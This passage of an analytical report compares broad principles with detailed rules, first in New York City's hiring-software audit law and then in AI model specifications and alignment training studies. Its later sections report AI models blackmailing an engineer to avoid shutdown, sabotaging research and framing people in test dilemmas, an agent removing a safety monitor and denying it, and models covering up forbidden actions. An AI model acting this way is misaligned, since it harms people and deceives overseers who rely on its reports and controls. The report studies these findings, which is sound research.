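The ratio matters to an employer only if the law covers its software. The law applies to tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and two managers could easily disagree about "substantially". The city's regulations narrow the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

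This definition is more specific, but it gives odd results. It covers an employer that bases 30% of its decision on the software's score and 10% on each of seven other criteria, but not one that bases 50% on the score and 50% on an interview, because neither criterion outweighs the other. Yet the software has more influence in the second case. If the definition is meant to catch the most influential tools, it misses some of them.

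Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the software's score. Even a recruiter who sees a candidate's score before reading their CV may not know how much it affected the decision. Two employers could rent the same software and truthfully reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit. American nursing-home inspectors could choose which of many rules to cite, but under New York City's law the employer decides whether the law applies to it, and an employer that decides it is exempt has no further duties under the law.

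A text can be vague about what people have to do, as in "Explain the decisions when appropriate", or about who has to do it. Local Law 144 is fairly precise about what an employer must do, but this precision is of little use if employers can decide in their own favour whether the law applies to them. Even where the wording is clear enough, as with "more weight than any other criterion", outsiders will find it hard to check because the evidence is inside the company.

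### The search for published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search employers' websites for up to 30 minutes per employer, as if they were applying for jobs. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the study mainly covers professional work. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about documents the students might have missed.

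| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published the required audit. The share of covered employers that had published one could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used software that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 14 did. Nothing on the other 253 websites could narrow that range. An employer with no audit online might have no such software, have decided that the law didn't cover it, never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers can send notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

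Twenty-three of the 26 employers that replied to the emails said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to answer. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

Some employers appear to have kept bad results to themselves. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the researchers found were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But Wright and colleagues report that some auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said many tools on the market violate that rule, and that several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Declining could make sense, since a low ratio is useful evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines.

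In the later study by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits contained a ratio below 0.8. This need not contradict the earlier figure of nine in 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small number of low ones can be spread across many audits. The later sample was also much larger.

Publication was supposed to help applicants choose, but it did this badly. The students often gave up searching after clicking through 17 or more pages. An applicant who does find the notice can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The applicant also can't tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

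### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In its guidance, the department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which they are unlikely to know if their employer illegally failed to tell them about the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias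 audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations in the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The two reviews could share at most one finding, an overlap of about 6%, compared with 8% for nursing-home inspectors in Wisconsin.

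The wording of the law probably explains little of this difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and some apparent violations needed no expertise to spot. For example, employers have to publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86% of the audits. In 2025 they knew of no enforcement action under the law. The 32 companies were also unlikely to include the worst offenders, since all of them had at least published something.

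Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Most of the test complaints never reached the department, however, so the lack of evidence it cited is weak evidence of compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

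The department accepted a recommendation to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their tools, which could help with the problem of scope. An inspector could then compare applicants' scores with the outcomes of their applications. If nobody with a score below 60 got an interview, the software was probably making the decision, whatever weight the employer claimed to give its scores.

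Enforcement may already be changing. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. An employer that has never considered whether the law covers its software would have to start with such a list.

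### Audits that exist because of the law

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it produced evidence. Employers had little reason to volunteer figures that a lawyer could use against them, yet within a month after the law took effect, researchers had found audits from 14 employers and five software companies. The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected all refer to the law. Critics know about the missing data, the impossible ratios and the random scores only because the law made the audits public.

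Although Wright and colleagues criticize the law, they think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their software does and consider whether they need it. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply. This changed the company's conduct, but nobody knows whether it made hiring fairer, because the people who took over the screening may be more or less biased than the software.

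One proposal would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Employers would then have little choice about whether the law covers them, but it would become over-inclusive, since some would have to pay for audits of scores that their recruiters ignore. A cheaper change would be to make every large employer state publicly whether it uses scoring software and, if it claims to be exempt, why. Inspectors could then investigate whether the statement was false, whereas they can do little when an employer's website simply doesn't mention software.

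## Instructions for AI models: general principles compared with detailed rules

AI companies can compare broad and detailed instructions for their own models under nearly the same conditions. Because a model is a computer file, researchers can make identical copies, train one on a single broad principle and another on a long list of rules, and give both the same thousands of cases. A comparison using people can't be as clean, because someone who has read the broad version can't forget it before reading the detailed one. Nor can anyone rerun New York's law with a different definition of hiring software to see whether the same employers would publish more audits.

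Large samples are also much easier to collect from models than from people. Reliably detecting a ten-point effect of the ACM code on one dilemma would have required about 390 people in each group, whereas a model can answer that many dilemmas in minutes. However, 10,000 answers from one model show precisely how that model interprets a text, but another company's model may interpret it differently.

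A developer can show a model the text at the start of a task, much as the ACM participants read the code before considering their dilemmas. The developer can also train the model on the text, or on examples based on it, which changes how the model behaves even when it is not shown the text.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, and several Claude models contributed. An earlier version was essentially a list of principles, according to The Decoder, but Anthropic decided that models needed to understand why certain behaviour matters. The new version explains its values at length and limits rigid rules to a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also uses the document to generate training data.

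Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* acknowledges that this reliance on judgement adapts better to new situations, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very costly, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution, in the legal terms used earlier, as mostly broad standards instead of clear-cut rules.

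In Kaplow's argument, rules suit questions that come up often, largely because they save each reader the effort of working out what a broad standard requires. A model can do that with very little effort, so this advantage is much smaller for models. Since a popular model faces similar questions millions of times, mistakes then matter far more than drafting costs. In the invented figures from the start of this report, a rule cost 90 more to draft than a broad standard, and a bad decision cost 20. Over a million decisions, one extra mistake per hundred adds 200,000 to the total. The best choice therefore depends almost entirely on which wording produces fewer mistakes, which experiments can help to measure.

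OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. It now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These are as broad as the principles in most AI ethics guidelines, but OpenAI adds a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

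The Spec's provisions also differ in strength. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that only the Spec itself can contain root-level instructions, which rank highest. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and the model can set aside a guideline when the context implies that it should.

Suppose the bank builds its customer-service chatbot on an OpenAI model and tells it never to discuss individual loan decisions. An applicant who was refused a loan asks the chatbot why. Under the chain of command, the bank's instruction takes priority over the applicant's question, so the chatbot should withhold the reasons. Two copies of the model would probably both do that, but they might differ on whether honesty and care require the chatbot to add that the applicant could complain to a manager.

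The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* noted that the company's goals can conflict and that ranking instructions in a chain of command helps the model handle the conflicts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* added that benefiting humanity was the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that acted on its own idea of what benefits humanity might ignore the people using it.

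OpenAI's October update gives judgement a larger role. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It also dropped most of its rules on style. Mowshowitz thinks the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts has, if anything, grown, even though these changes look like a step towards Anthropic's approach. He still reads the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character, and he regrets that OpenAI removed the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious".

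The Spec also contains worked cases, which could help a model in the way that court decisions help drivers judge what speed is reasonable in fog. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new cases are too easy, because several considerations all favour the same answer. Easy cases may give a model little help with hard ones, just as a ruling that 120 miles per hour is unreasonable in fog wouldn't help many drivers decide how fast to go.

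One new root-level rule is much more specific. The model should "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An inspector with a record of its actions could often tell whether the model followed this rule.

However, clear wording does not guarantee compliance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the update, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. It is hard to read "honesty and transparency" as permitting this, so more precise wording would probably not have prevented it.

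### One sentence or a long list

The first direct comparison of general and specific principles for models dates from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined whether one sentence, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific principles. They had an AI model compare possible answers using written principles, then trained a chatbot on that model's preferences instead of people's ratings.

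For the largest models, it mostly could. They became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like gaining power, although the sentence doesn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave the researchers finer control over particular kinds of harm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, adds that the model with the general principle was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on human ratings.

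A model can use such a vague sentence because it was trained on a great deal of writing about what is good for people. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that this is also the method's weakness. The model fills in the meaning from training data that represent some perspectives better than others, and the developer may not notice the bias before releasing the model.

The two bank managers also used their own ideas to interpret "when appropriate", but they reached different answers, so a customer could discover that the phrase was open to interpretation. If every branch used the same model, all of them might explain the same refusals and withhold the reasons for the same others, and the bank would look consistent even if the model's interpretation was bad.

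The 2023 experiment also tested what models said, as the ACM experiment did with people. A chatbot that expresses no desire for power may still act differently when it can send emails and delete files. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it.

### Three hundred thousand conflicts between values

Values that look compatible in a list can conflict in a particular case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such conflicts using more than 300,000 generated scenarios, each of which forced a choice between two legitimate values. The researchers gave the scenarios to twelve leading models from several companies and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

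The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, nearly a quarter of the total. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often the models would disagree about ordinary requests. The twelve models also weren't all trained on the same text, so some of the divergence reflects differences between companies rather than different readings of one document.

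When researchers checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, they found violations 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where the twelve models in the study disagreed most as in less divisive ones. In these high-disagreement cases, they found principles that contradicted each other, wording with more than one reasonable interpretation, and passages too coarse to distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

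They propose using disagreement between models to find the parts of a specification that need clarifying. This seems a sensible use of the method, though models could both disagree and make mistakes on a hard case even if the text were perfectly clear. Drafters can use disagreement to decide which passages to reread, but they still have to find out whether the wording is at fault.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a violation. The researchers used three AI models as judges, whose agreement was only 0.42 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. If each judge approved about half of the answers, any two of them would have agreed about 71% of the time. The two people who scored companies on the White House commitments agreed slightly more, with a kappa of roughly 0.51.

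The judges had the full text of a long and fairly detailed document and the complete answers they were judging, but this was evidently not enough to make them agree. A company that reports how often its model follows a specification should therefore report which judge it used, and preferably how often a different judge reached the same verdict.

### Borrowing from the courts

Lawyers have long dealt with readers who interpret the same text differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies two of their remedies to AI. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite a rule that causes disputes, while judges can keep the wording and follow shared conventions of interpretation, such as giving a specific provision priority over a general one.

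The researchers tested two approaches on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A panel of AI models judged whether the responses followed various rules. The researchers either automatically revised ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement on the panel, or kept each rule as it was and told the judges how to interpret it. Both approaches made the judgements significantly more consistent.

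The success of the interpretive instructions suggests that readers can come to agree on a broad standard without anyone replacing it with detailed rules. The Braithwaites credited shared training and discussion with much the same effect in Australia.

Rewriting rules until the judges agree can produce rules that no longer serve their purpose. Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to treat users with respect, and the judges disagree about sarcasm. Replacing the rule with a list of forbidden insults would bring agreement close to 100%, but a chatbot could then treat every user with contempt without breaking it. Anyone who revises rules this way needs to check separately that the new version still does what the old one was meant to do.

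### Training a model on reasons

The best evidence for explaining values to models comes from Anthropic. In 2025, the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

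The researchers first tried the obvious approach. They generated thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. In the next attempt, they prompted the model that produced the examples to think about its ethics and values, so that the transcripts contained good reasons as well as good behaviour. They removed this prompt before training.

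The third approach instead used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model has no decision of its own to make and nothing to gain from behaving badly.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
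| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The percentages are averages over three kinds of test, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

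The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude wrote a first answer to each dilemma and then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. When the researchers used the same dilemmas but left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

The researchers also looked at separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but not the audit results. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall category for misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

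Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes the test less useful as a warning while leaving most of the underlying problem in place. A bank would have the same difficulty if it trained its staff only on the letters an inspector was going to read.

In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled more of the constitution's content also tended to behave better, so the training did more than teach them to recite it.

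These results support explaining the reasons for a rule, but they do not show that vague guidance works better than specific guidance. The successful training included thousands of detailed examples, each applying a value to a particular situation, so it resembled a large collection of well-argued precedents more than a page of principles. The researchers also did not train copies of one model on Anthropic's constitution and on a rulebook like the Model Spec, then compare the results. That experiment would provide the most direct evidence for choosing between the two, and an AI company could afford to run it.

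The researchers are also unsure why the training worked. They suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on habits from its original training data, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model may be able to explain the constitution without having adopted it, as an employee might with a company's code.

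### Seven months later

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026). Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with the measurements from May, because training on reasons can carry over to different situations much better than training on test cases does and still not carry over far enough. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered a limited number of situations, that most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that the methods might become less effective as models grew more capable.

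But the December assessment should lower confidence that explaining values to a model is enough. Anthropic had applied the methods from the May study to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, yet Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that a model can do well on the blackmail test and still do serious harm elsewhere. The training may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

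Checking is becoming harder too. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Even if a model explains its decision well in ethical terms, an inspector can't assume that the explanation describes how it reached the decision. Anthropic's researchers now hope to examine the model's internal activity as well, which inspectors can't do with a nursing-home manager.

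### What might carry over to people

Some faults in a guideline affect both people and models. If two principles contradict each other, for example, civil servants will run into the contradiction just as a model will. Models could therefore be used to test draft guidelines meant for people. The bank could give several models its sentence about explaining decisions "when appropriate", along with 500 past refusals, and ask which applicants should get reasons. If the models disagreed about cases of suspected fraud, the bank would know that it needed to add an example about fraud.

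Agreement between the models would be less informative. They have learned from much of the same writing, so they may share an interpretation that a loan officer or a refused applicant would find strange. The bank would still have to test the draft with some people.

The advice experiment also suggests a training exercise for people. Civil servants could advise an imaginary colleague on a dilemma, explain their reasons and then revise their advice after reading the relevant guidance. This fits the hope behind the British guidance that attitudes will carry over to new projects. But it is only a hypothesis that the exercise would work for people, and the amount of practice may matter a great deal. The advice experiment used three million tokens, which is over two million words or about twenty long books, whereas many participants in the ACM experiment probably spent a few minutes on the code.

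Training a model also works differently from teaching people. It directly adjusts the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and the developer can repeat it until the results improve. What works on a model can be a poor guide to teaching people. For example, Kutasov and colleagues report that misbehaviour fell further when the good examples came after an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve one's goals, but presumably no government would begin an ethics course with that instruction.

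Models and employees also have different motives. A developer at a car company may understand why test-evading software is wrong and write it anyway, because refusing could mean losing a promotion. A model has no career to protect, though it can still pursue a goal at other people's expense, as the blackmail tests showed. A method that stops a model from doing this might not change the behaviour of an employee who is afraid of a manager. Likewise, the evidence that enforcement improves conduct at work may have little bearing on models.

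Finally, one model often grades another's behaviour. In the May study, Claude wrote the advice, revised it to fit the constitution and then learned from it. If a similar model also judges the results, it may approve an answer because it shares the first model's interpretation of the constitution, including any mistakes.

A company could measure this problem by asking people to judge a random sample of answers without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Suppose two AI judges approve the same 90 answers out of 100, and an outside panel of people finds that 20 of those 90 violate the constitution. The AI judges' agreement would then be weak evidence of compliance. The company would also need to check how often the panel members agreed with one another, since they would be interpreting the same broad wording.
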